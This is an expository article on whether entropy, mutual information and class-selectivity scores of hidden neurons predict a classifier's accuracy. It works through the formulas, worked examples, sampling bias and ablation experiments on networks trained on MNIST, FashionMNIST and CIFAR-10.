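# Entropy, mutual information and class selectivity as indicators of what hidden neurons contribute to a classifier

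## Hidden neurons, activation functions and the question of what predicts accuracy

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The layers between input and output consist of simple units called hidden neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. Training adjusts all the neurons together until the outputs are accurate enough. Nobody specifies what each neuron should do, so what each one contributes has to be determined empirically after training.

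One way to estimate what each hidden neuron contributes is to run the trained network on several thousand labelled inputs, record each neuron's outputs, and compute a score from them. Computing such a score, or indicator, doesn't change the network. Common choices are how much a neuron's output varies (entropy), how much information the output carries about the class (mutual information), and how much the output for one class differs from the output for the others (class selectivity). Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether any of these predicts accuracy, partly because "predicts accuracy" can mean several different things.

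### From input to class probabilities

Much of the early work used the plainest architecture, the fully connected feedforward network. Signals run from input to output without loops, and every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Suppose the layer before has $n$ neurons, with activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on some input. A neuron in the next layer first forms a weighted sum $z$ and then outputs its own activation $a$:

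$$z = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b, \qquad a = \sigma(z).$$

The $w$ are the weights, one for each connection. The bias $b$ shifts the sum up or down regardless of the input, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. For the first hidden layer, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the pixel values. A neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.8, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.1 has a sum of 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its output is $\sigma(0.3)$.

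Without $\sigma$, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, though *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for particle physicists, adds that deeper networks can often achieve the same with fewer parameters.

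The last layer has one neuron for each of the $C$ classes. The softmax function, $v_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_k e^{u_k}$, turns these neurons' raw sums $u_1, \dots, u_C$ into positive probabilities that add up to 1. For example, sums of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, normally measured on test images not used in training.

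Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one input is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. This loss can change even when accuracy does not. If a change to the network lowers the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that input rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the network still classifies it correctly. Experiments on single neurons sometimes report loss and sometimes accuracy, so it is worth checking which.

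Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional rather than fully connected. In a convolutional network, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Because every position in the grid shares the same weights, researchers count the feature map as one neuron and average its activations when they need a single number.

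### Activation functions

The experiments on neuron scores mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or the sigmoid. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is the other traditional choice.

| Function | Formula | Output range | Output for a sum of −2 | Output for a sum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | $[0, \infty)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| tanh | $(e^z - e^{-z})/(e^z + e^{-z})$ | $(-1, 1)$ | −0.96 | 0.96 |

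The sigmoid is a smooth version of a step function. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recounts that the artificial neurons McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 either fired or did not, and that researchers needed a function with a slope when they turned to training by gradients. The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.25 and falls towards zero for large positive or negative sums. The tanh function is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, so its slope also fades at both ends. The training signal that reaches an early layer contains a product of such slopes, so four sigmoid layers shrink it by a factor of at least 256, ignoring the weights. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, which is a large part of why it became the usual choice for hidden layers.

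When scoring neurons, the outputs matter more than the slopes. A ReLU neuron is naturally "off" when its sum is negative, because it then outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the next layer. A sigmoid neuron never outputs zero, so an experimenter who sets its output to zero gives it a value it could not have produced itself. For tanh, zero is the middle of the range, and a strongly negative sum produces an output about as large in magnitude as a strongly positive one. The same score or intervention can therefore mean different things for different activation functions.

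Practice has changed somewhat since 2018. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), hidden units now rarely use the sigmoid, and most networks use ReLU, GELU or a close variant. GELU multiplies the sum $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its graph looks like ReLU with a rounded corner and dips slightly below zero for moderately negative sums. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also lists SwiGLU, in which one weighted sum acts as a gate on another, among the most popular choices in large models. Results for ReLU neurons therefore still concern a widely used function, but they do not carry over directly to gated units.

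### Training, regularizers and data

Training starts from random weights, processes the labelled examples in small batches, and after each batch moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A different random start yields a different network, which is why a careful study trains dozens of copies before it draws conclusions about neurons. Practitioners usually add one or more regularizers, which discourage the network from simply memorizing its training examples:

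- Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step.
- Weight decay, or L2 regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so keeps them small.
- Batch normalization shifts and rescales the inputs to a layer, using their mean and spread over the current batch, and then applies a further scale and shift that the network learns. Its original purpose was to steady training, but it also acts as a regularizer.

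Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. FashionMNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels, and is much harder to classify. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing gets about one image in ten right.

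Both the problems and the networks are small. A typical network for MNIST has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs, for a total of 200 hidden neurons and 89,610 weights and biases. By contrast, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) analysed language models with up to about 2 million neurons.

### Why researchers score single neurons

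The habit of studying neurons individually came from neuroscience, where an electrode records one cell at a time. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats around 1960 encouraged the idea that a single cell can represent a specific feature of the scene. The extreme version of this view is the "grandmother neuron", a cell that responds only to one person or category. Others held that the brain spreads its representations over populations of cells, and the debate was never fully settled.

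Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, looked for grandmother neurons in an artificial network. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on unlabeled stills from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested each neuron as a face detector, counting an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded a threshold. On 37,000 test images, the best neuron was right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". For cat faces, the best neuron reached 74.8 percent. Choosing the best neuron and the best of 20 thresholds on the test images inflates these figures, but probably only a little, since the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 67.0 percent on faces. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best neuron's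 accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 percent.

The idea of "cat neurons" became popular. It appealed to people because a neuron that responds to cats and little else seems to show what the network has learned in terms a person can understand. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) mentions sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons, along with the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" of human neuroscience. There was also a practical motive, because if an easily computed score could identify the neurons a network can do without, engineers could delete them and run a smaller network.

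The cat neuron, though, showed only that an observer can tell from one neuron whether an image contains a cat. Finding out whether the network relies on that neuron takes a different experiment. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier work on selective neurons and found that none of it had tested whether those neurons were necessary to the network's output. They then removed neurons from image classifiers and concluded that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much the network depends on it.

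Within weeks, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) concluded in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that in ReLU networks both mutual information and selectivity do correlate with a neuron's importance, provided one compares only neurons in the same layer.

### Three things that "predicts accuracy" can mean

Both of those conclusions concern the neuron claim, which compares neurons within a single trained network. Let $s_j$ be the score of neuron $j$, $A$ the accuracy of the intact network, and $A_{-j}$ its accuracy when the output of neuron $j$ is fixed at a constant. The neuron claim is that $A - A_{-j}$ tends to be larger where $s_j$ is larger. One can also remove neurons in groups, starting with either the high scorers or the low scorers, and see which order reduces accuracy more.

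The network claim is that, across many trained networks, the average score over all of a network's neurons rises or falls with its test accuracy. Testing this does not require removing any neurons. But each network supplies only one data point, and whatever made the networks differ (learning rate, regularizer, size) may have affected the average score and the accuracy independently.

The layer claim also compares networks, but its predictor is the information that all the neurons in a layer together carry about the class. This is not the sum of their individual scores, and it is much harder to estimate. If each neuron counts as on or off, one neuron and ten classes make a table with 20 cells, which a few thousand images are enough to fill. A layer of 100 such neurons has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, about $10^{30}$. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) still describes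 such estimates as depending on settings whose bias often obscures the signal.

*Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Chen, 2019) proposes the entropy of a layer's activation patterns as a measure of a model's accuracy. It reports that in a well-trained network, this entropy falls from layer to layer when all the images belong to one class. This evidence does not establish the layer claim, because it compares the layers of a network that is already accurate. Supporting the proposal would require comparing networks of differing accuracy and showing that entropy varies with accuracy.

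Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If removing the more selective neurons does the most harm within each of two networks, the neuron claim holds in both, but this doesn't show which network has the higher average selectivity or whether that network is more accurate. Individual and joint information can also differ. Two neurons that are exact copies can both score highly, although removing one would leave the layer with just as much information about the class, and two neurons that are each uninformative alone may together determine the class.

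Researchers sometimes infer the role of individual neurons from comparisons between networks, though such comparisons don't establish it. Dravid and colleagues found that the neurons which recur across independently trained models become more selective as the models grow. Larger models also tend to have lower loss, but because size changes along with both selectivity and loss, the trend doesn't show how much a given model would lose without its selective neurons. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered the average selectivity in their networks, and partly on that ground they suggest that highly selective neurons may harm performance. But batch normalization changes much more than selectivity, so the drop in selectivity could be a side effect.

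## Computing the three indicators for one neuron

The neuron claim and the network claim both start from a score for every hidden neuron. Entropy and mutual information each have one standard definition, but class selectivity has several. Two of them are covered here, so the three indicators give four scores. Morcos and colleagues compared a neuron's average activation for its strongest class with its average for the other classes. Amjad and colleagues compared the whole distribution of a neuron's outputs for one class with the distribution for all images.

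### From activations to a table of counts

The procedure for three of the four scores comes from *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2021), the journal version of the 2018 preprint:

1. Run labelled images that played no part in training through the network, and record every hidden neuron's activation on every image.
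2. Quantize the activations, which means sorting them into a small number of bins. With two bins, a neuron is simply "on" or "off" for each image.
3. For each neuron, count how often each bin occurs together with each class.
4. Divide the counts by the number of images, and compute the scores from the resulting proportions.

The images used to score neurons have to be new to the network, because a network can fit its training images so closely that its neurons separate the classes better on those images than on others. Amjad and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for scoring (12,000 each for MNIST and FashionMNIST, 10,000 for CIFAR-10) and measured accuracy on the test set. Morcos and colleagues used the test set for both. With thousands of images, sharing one set probably makes little difference, but separate sets prevent a few odd images from shifting both a neuron's score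 and its measured importance.

Suppose there are 12,000 images, 1,200 from each of ten classes. A neuron is on for 960 of the images in class 3 and for 60 of the images in each other class. Its table of counts is:

| | Class 3 | Each of the other nine classes | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 960 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Off | 240 | 1,140 | 10,500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

Entropy, mutual information and the divergence-based version of selectivity depend only on this table. Filling it takes one pass through the recorded activations, and the arithmetic then uses just 20 cells per neuron, so scoring takes little computation once the network has processed the images.

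### Entropy, class information and KL selectivity

Let $T$ be the neuron's quantized output and $Y$ the true class. Let $p(t)$ be the share of all images with output $t$, $p(y)$ the share that belong to class $y$, and $p(t \mid y)$ the share of class $y$'s images with output $t$. Neuron entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t),$$

where a term with $p(t) = 0$ counts as zero. The logarithm to base 2 gives a result in bits. An on/off neuron has an entropy of 0 if it is in the same state for every image, and an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, if it is on for exactly half of them. The neuron in the table is on for 12.5 percent of the images, so its entropy is 0.544 bits.

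A neuron can vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the class. It might respond to the brightness of the background, for instance. Mutual information removes the variation that remains among images of the same class:

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y), \qquad H(T \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\, H(T \mid Y = y).$$

Here $H(T \mid Y = y)$ is the entropy of the output over the images of class $y$ alone. The example neuron is on for 80 percent of the images in class 3, which gives 0.722 bits, and for 5 percent of the images in every other class, which gives 0.286 bits. The weighted average is 0.330 bits, so the neuron's class information is 0.544 − 0.330 = 0.214 bits.

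Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$, the amount by which the neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the class. Ten equally frequent classes have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. One on/off neuron can provide at most 1 of those bits, so telling ten classes apart without error takes at least four such neurons. Mutual information is zero exactly when the output and the class are statistically independent.

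Class information is an average over all images, which works against a neuron that responds to one rare class. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, a neuron that is on for every image of one class and for nothing else has a class information of only 0.011 bits, although it identifies its class perfectly. This is why Amjad and colleagues added a score that considers the classes one at a time. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference distribution $Q$:

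$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the usual sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. For each class, let $D_y$ be the divergence of the neuron's outputs on that class from its outputs on all images. KL selectivity is the largest of these values:

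$$D_y = \sum_t p(t \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}, \qquad \text{KL selectivity} = \max_y D_y.$$

For the example neuron, $D_y$ is 1.72 bits for class 3 and 0.047 bits for each other class, so its KL selectivity is 1.72 bits. The score cannot exceed $\log_2 (1/p(y))$, where $y$ is the class with the largest $D_y$, because that class is part of the overall distribution. This limit is 3.32 bits with ten equally frequent classes and 9.97 bits with 1,000, so KL selectivities from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

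Taking the maximum also discards which class attained it. Amjad and colleagues point out that one class may be so easy to recognize that it attains the maximum for every neuron in a layer. All the neurons then have high scores, but selecting neurons by those scores may be useless for separating the other classes. Their remedy is to keep the full list of divergences, one per class, and choose neurons that together cover all the classes.

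### The selectivity index

The score that Morcos and colleagues used comes from neuroscience and requires no quantization. It starts from the neuron's mean activation for each class. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the highest of these means and $\mu_{-\max}$ the mean activation across all the other classes. Then

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

The index is 0 if the mean is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. If the example neuron outputs 1 whenever it is on, its index is (0.80 − 0.05)/(0.80 + 0.05) = 0.88. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so a neuron whose mean activation is twice as high for its strongest class as for the rest has an index of 0.33, whether the means are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100.

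For a neuron that never fires, the class selectivity index would be zero divided by zero. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added $10^{-7}$ to the denominator, which makes the index 0 for such a neuron. They chose this index partly because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, so a training algorithm can raise or lower it. Scores computed from on/off counts lack this property because a small change in a weight usually leaves every count unchanged.

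The index requires non-negative activations, which ReLU and the sigmoid produce. With tanh or GELU, the means can be negative, and the index is then no longer meaningful. If the strongest class has a mean of 0.2 and the others have a mean of −0.1, the index is 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the others have a mean of −0.2, the denominator is zero. At −0.3 the index is −5, even though the gap between the classes has widened.

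*Feature contamination* (2024) applies a version with absolute values in the denominator to GELU layers, among others. The absolute values keep the result between 0 and 1, but every neuron with a positive mean for its strongest class and a negative mean overall scores 1 (apart from a tiny constant in the denominator), however close the two means are. This version also compares the strongest class with the mean of all classes, including the strongest. With ten equally frequent classes, a neuron that fires for just one of them scores 0.82 rather than 1. Values from the two versions shouldn't appear side by side without conversion.

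Other scores called "class selectivity" measure something else. The "class selectivity index" in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) depends only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It is 1 if all of those images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different class. A neuron can therefore score 1 while also responding moderately to all the other images.

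*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) gives a more recent definition of selectivity, which compares each neuron with the others in its network. It uses every neuron's mutual information with a given concept's yes/no label to find the share of neurons at least as informative as the one in question. The negative logarithm of this share is the neuron's surprisal. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

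They applied this to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, using emergency-department records as data and diagnostic codes as concepts. Most neurons were not selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best neuron-concept pair was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. Since the score depends on ranks, some neuron has to come first for every concept, even if it carries little information. In one of the other two tasks, the best pair had the highest possible surprisal, but its selectivity was only 0.30.

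### Four neurons with different scores

The differences between the four scores are easier to see with idealized neurons. This example has ten equally frequent classes and neurons that output 1 when on and 0 when off. Neuron A is on for every image of class 3 and for no others. Neuron B is on for every image of five of the classes. Neuron C is on for a random half of the images in each class, and neuron D is never on.

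| Neuron | On for | Neuron entropy (bits) | Class information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Class 3 only | 0.469 | 0.469 | 3.32 | 1 |
| B | Five of the ten classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.385 |
| C | A random half of the images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A is on for a tenth of the images, so its entropy is $-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 = 0.469$ bits. The class fully determines A's output, which therefore has no entropy within a class, so A's class information is also 0.469 bits. For class 3 the divergence is $\log_2 (1/0.1) = 3.32$ bits, the highest value possible with ten classes.

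B leaves five candidate classes whether it is on or off, so it reduces the uncertainty from $\log_2 10$ to $\log_2 5$, by exactly 1 bit. Its selectivity index is lower because four of the nine classes other than the strongest also switch it on. The mean activation across those nine classes is 4/9, which gives an index of (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9) = 0.385.

B and C tie for the highest entropy, although C's output is unrelated to the class. B has more class information than A, but A is more selective than B by either measure. Someone who wanted to keep just one of these neurons would therefore choose differently depending on the score, even with every score calculated correctly.

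The scores differ because neuron entropy measures whether the output varies from image to image at all, while class information measures how much the output narrows down the class, averaged over all images. KL selectivity measures how unusual the neuron's behaviour is on its most distinctive class. The selectivity index measures how much higher the average activation is for one class than for the rest. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that a neuron with a little information about every class would have a low index, and they repeated their experiments with mutual information for this reason.

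KL selectivity and the index produce the same ranking in this table, but they can differ. If neuron A were reversed, so that it was off for class 3 and on for every other class, its entropy, class information and KL selectivity would stay the same, because being off would identify class 3 just as well as being on did. Its index would fall from 1 to 0.06, because the index is high only when the neuron responds much more strongly to one class than to the others.

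The indicators also diverge for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron is on for ten of the 1,200 images in class 3 and off for the other 11,990 images. Its index is 1, the same as A's, because it fires for no other class, but its class information is 0.003 bits and its KL selectivity is 0.017 bits. A neuron can thus have a high index even if it is off for nearly all the images of its own class, so it helps to report how often the neuron fires along with its index.

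The selectivity index and class information also fall at different rates when a neuron is imperfect. The neuron from the table of counts is a noisy version of A that switches on for 80 percent of the images in class 3 and 5 percent of those in every other class. Its index is still 0.88, but its class information is 0.214 bits, less than half of A's 0.469. The neuron responds to few images in each of the other nine classes, but together these account for 540 of the 1,500 images that switch it on.

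None of the four scores uses neuron A's outgoing weights. If every weight from A to the next layer were zero, A's scores would stay the same, even though removing A would not change the network's outputs.

### Which scores bound the others

Neuron entropy is at least as large as class information, because class information is entropy minus a non-negative quantity. The two are equal when the class fully determines the output, as it does for A, B and D.

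KL selectivity is also at least as large as class information. Writing mutual information in terms of joint proportions makes this visible:

$$I(T;Y) = \sum_{y}\sum_{t} p(t,y) \log_2 \frac{p(t,y)}{p(t)\,p(y)} = \sum_y p(y) \sum_t p(t \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)} = \sum_y p(y)\, D_y.$$

The middle step uses $p(t,y) = p(y)\,p(t \mid y)$. Class information is therefore the average of the class divergences, weighted by class frequency. KL selectivity is the largest of those divergences, so class information cannot exceed it. For A the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits, which agrees with the table.

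Lemma 2 in the preprint by Amjad, Liu and Geiger also states that KL selectivity and class information are equal only if both are zero. Neuron B is a counterexample because its divergence is 1 bit for each of the ten classes, which makes both measures 1 bit. Class information is the average of the class divergences and KL selectivity is the largest, so the two are equal exactly when every class has the same divergence, whether or not it is zero. The preprint's proof shows only that zero class information implies zero KL selectivity.

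Amjad and colleagues don't repeat the mistaken condition in the journal version. They correctly state there that KL selectivity is an upper bound on mutual information and that one is zero exactly when the other is, but they still refer readers to the preprint's appendix for details. The error does not affect their experiments, which depend on the order of the neurons, not on when the two scores are equal.

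No such bound connects entropy and KL selectivity. A has the lower entropy but a much higher KL selectivity, and C has an entropy of 1 bit but a KL selectivity of zero.

### Choosing the bins

Amjad and colleagues used two bins, or one bit per neuron, with the threshold at 0 for ReLU and at 0.5 for the sigmoid. The ReLU threshold separates a neuron's off state from its on state. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses the same division because a ReLU network computes a single affine function, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant, for all inputs that switch on the same set of neurons. A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero, but it passes a signal on both sides of that threshold. The division is therefore more arbitrary, which may have weakened the sigmoid results.

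Quantizing can remove class information but cannot add any. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 5 for images of class 3 and 1 for all others. With the threshold at 0, it is on for every image, so its neuron entropy, class information and KL selectivity are all zero. With the threshold at 2, it has the same scores as neuron A. Its selectivity index is computed from the raw activations, so it is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.67 at both thresholds.

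Something like this seems to have happened in one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Amjad and colleagues trained. It had hidden layers of 1,000, 750, 500 and 250 ReLU neurons, and more than half of the neurons in the second layer had zero entropy. Dead neurons also have zero entropy, but removing them doesn't reduce accuracy, and removing these neurons did. The researchers concluded that these neurons were active on every input and that the size of their activation carried the information.

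When Amjad and colleagues used more bins, the individual scores shifted, but the ranking within a layer stayed fairly stable. Removing neurons in order of their scores therefore produced nearly the same accuracy curves as before.

Comparisons between layers were more sensitive to the number of quantization bits. In a sigmoid network trained on FashionMNIST with L2 regularization, KL selectivity rose from the first hidden layer to the second, but the increase appeared only with two or three bits. In a small ReLU network trained on the same dataset with dropout, the second layer looked less selective than the first with one bit, but the two layers had similar values with finer bins. One bit therefore seems adequate for ranking neurons within a layer, but an average difference between layers is worth checking with finer bins.

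Very fine bins cause a different problem. If the neuron's output differs for every image and each output gets its own bin, every bin contains one image and therefore one class. The estimated class information is then the full 3.32 bits, even for a neuron with random weights. With many bins, a neuron can also score highly when the classes alternate along its range of outputs, even though a neuron in the next layer could not separate them with one weight and one threshold. A single threshold measures only how well one cut through that range separates the classes, which is easier to interpret.

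The position of the bins also matters. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends bins with equal numbers of observations for roughly normal data, because the outermost bins would be nearly empty if all bins had equal width. Bins with equal counts work for class information but would make neuron entropy useless. If each neuron's threshold were its own median, every neuron would be on for half the images and have an entropy of 1 bit, unless many of its outputs were identical.

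In a convolutional network, we must also decide how to score a feature map, which has a value at each position. Averaging the map works for the selectivity index, but thresholding that average at zero works poorly. The average of a ReLU feature map is zero only if every position is off, so nearly all maps could count as on for nearly all images. Amjad and colleagues restricted their experiments to fully connected networks. They considered scoring each position separately, but thought a score for the whole map would be better because neighbouring positions are strongly correlated. They did not design such a score.

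### How many images are enough

A finite sample makes neurons look more informative than they are. Neuron C is on for half of each class in principle, but in a real sample it might be on for 612 of the 1,200 images in one class and 590 in another. These chance differences count as class information, and they can only raise C's estimate because mutual information is never negative.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the leading term of this bias. For $r$ bins, $s$ classes and $n$ images it is

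$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n} \text{ nats} = \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

where a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. With two bins, ten classes and 12,000 images, the bias is 9/24,000 = 0.000375 nats, or about 0.0005 bits. This is negligible beside A's 0.469 bits. Neuron entropy has a bias in the other direction, of less than 0.0001 bits.

The bias would become a concern with more bins or fewer images. By the same formula, eight bins instead of two would raise it to 0.004 bits, and 200 images instead of 12,000 would raise it to 0.03 bits. Simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* confirm both effects. Neuroscientists face this problem more often, because an animal completes far fewer trials than a network can process images. In *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits*, two bins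 per neuron already meant estimating 36 probabilities from a limited number of trials. More bins would have made it harder to tell an impossible combination from one that had not occurred yet.

Selectivity scores have a larger bias because they are computed from whichever class is most extreme. With 1,200 images in each of the ten classes, neuron C's KL selectivity would average roughly 0.002 bits, about four times the bias in its class information. Its selectivity index would average about 0.02, although both scores should be zero. These errors are small, but they grow quickly as classes shrink to a few dozen images.

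To test whether a neuron has any class information, one can multiply the estimate in nats by $2n$ and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom. Here there are 9 degrees of freedom, and an estimate above about 0.001 bits is significant at the 5 percent level. Among 200 uninformative neurons, about ten would pass this test by chance. A neuron that does have class information can also pass the test with far too little of it to matter.

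Shuffling the labels is an alternative for class information and both selectivity scores, but not for neuron entropy, which doesn't depend on the labels. Randomly reassigning the class labels to the images removes any real connection with the neuron's output, so any remaining score is due to chance. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* applies this to brain recordings, subtracting the information left after 100 random shuffles. The correction slightly underestimates the true value when it is high. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) uses shuffling as a significance test for artificial neurons. It compares each neuron's mutual information with that of 10,000 time-scrambled versions and adjusts the threshold for the number of neurons tested.

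For single on/off neurons and thousands of images, these corrections rarely change a ranking. They become essential when several neurons are analyzed together, because each additional neuron doubles the number of possible on/off patterns. For ten neurons and 12,000 images, the same formula gives a bias of about 0.55 bits, which is more than neuron A's class information.

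## Testing an indicator by removing neurons

To test whether a network's accuracy depends on a high-scoring neuron, researchers usually fix the neuron's output at a constant (ablation) and measure accuracy again.

A neuron's responses can be a poor predictor of the effect of intervening on it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy image noise. Restoring those neurons did not improve how well the network reconstructed the images.

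### Turning a ranking into accuracy curves

Amjad and colleagues tested their indicators by cumulative ablation, which works as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by the indicator, either within one layer or across the whole network.
2. Ablate the lowest-ranked neurons, a few more at each step, and record test accuracy without retraining.
3. Start again from the intact network and ablate from the top of the ranking.
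4. Start again and ablate in random order.
5. Repeat all this on many networks trained from different random weights, and average the curves.

They averaged over 50 networks for each setting on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and over 35 on CIFAR-10.

All the curves for a layer start and end at the same accuracy. At the start the network is intact. At the end every neuron in the layer is constant, so the network gives the same answer for every image and gets one in ten right on a balanced ten-class test set. Any evidence about the indicator lies in between. Let $A_{\text{low}}(k)$, $A_{\text{high}}(k)$ and $A_{\text{rand}}(k)$ be the accuracy after ablating $k$ neurons from the bottom of the ranking, from the top, and in random order. A high score goes with high importance if, over most of the range,

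$$A_{\text{low}}(k) > A_{\text{rand}}(k) > A_{\text{high}}(k).$$

Checking only one of the two inequalities can mislead, as the other possible patterns show.

| Lowest scores first | Highest scores first | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above random | Below random | High scorers matter more |
| Below random | Above random | Low scorers matter more |
| Close to random | Close to random | The score is unrelated to importance, or most neurons can stand in for one another |
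| Below random | Below random | High scorers matter, but the score misses something that low scorers contribute |

Removing the highest-scoring neurons first tests whether the network depends on them, while removing the lowest-scoring neurons first tests whether the highest-scoring ones are enough on their own. The two tests can give different numbers of neurons. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both on individual predictions of a language model, ranking components by how much they contributed to the predicted word. Removing 13 components changed the prediction, but eight were enough to produce it when all the others at that position were set to zero. Eight random components never produced the predicted word in 115 predictions.

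The test needs a random order for comparison because removing almost any large set of neurons does some harm. A single random order could be unrepresentative, so Morcos and colleagues used ten for each network. The random removals also have to be done on the same networks as the removals guided by the indicator, because networks differ in how well they tolerate random ablation. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random start, the order of the data and the learning rate, the five that did best on new images withstood random ablation better than the five that did worst. Dropout also affects this tolerance. In their MNIST networks trained with dropout, training accuracy hardly fell until the share of ablated neurons exceeded the share that dropout had switched off during training.

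More recent studies often match the random set to the selected one. Dravid and colleagues ablated the 2,672 neurons in a small language model that had counterparts in another model, then ablated five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Removing the selected neurons did far more damage. If the random sets had been drawn from the whole network, the difference could have reflected which layers the neurons were in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also matches its random sets by size and component type.

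### One neuron at a time or many together

The most direct test is to ablate each neuron alone and compare the loss of accuracy with the neuron's score. This test is misleading when two neurons are duplicates and the network needs only one of them, because both appear unimportant even though the network fails without the pair. Amjad and colleagues' networks had many more neurons than the task required, so they chose cumulative ablation instead.

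Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect directly by ablating pairs of neurons. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of only 20 and 10 ReLU neurons and classified 94.6 percent of the test digits correctly. In the first hidden layer, ablating two neurons together often reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. With one pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, but it classified those same sixes correctly with either neuron removed alone.

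Removing two neurons together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses even when neither duplicates the other, though Meyes and colleagues take such a result as evidence of redundancy. Suppose the raw sum for the correct class leads its nearest rival by 3, and two neurons contribute 2 each to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both changes the lead to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The two neurons might still respond to different features of the image. Distinguishing this case from redundancy requires a measure of how much information the neurons share.

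In larger networks, the effect of one neuron can be too small to measure. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ablated neurons in groups because ablating single neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed the loss so little that noise could easily dominate.

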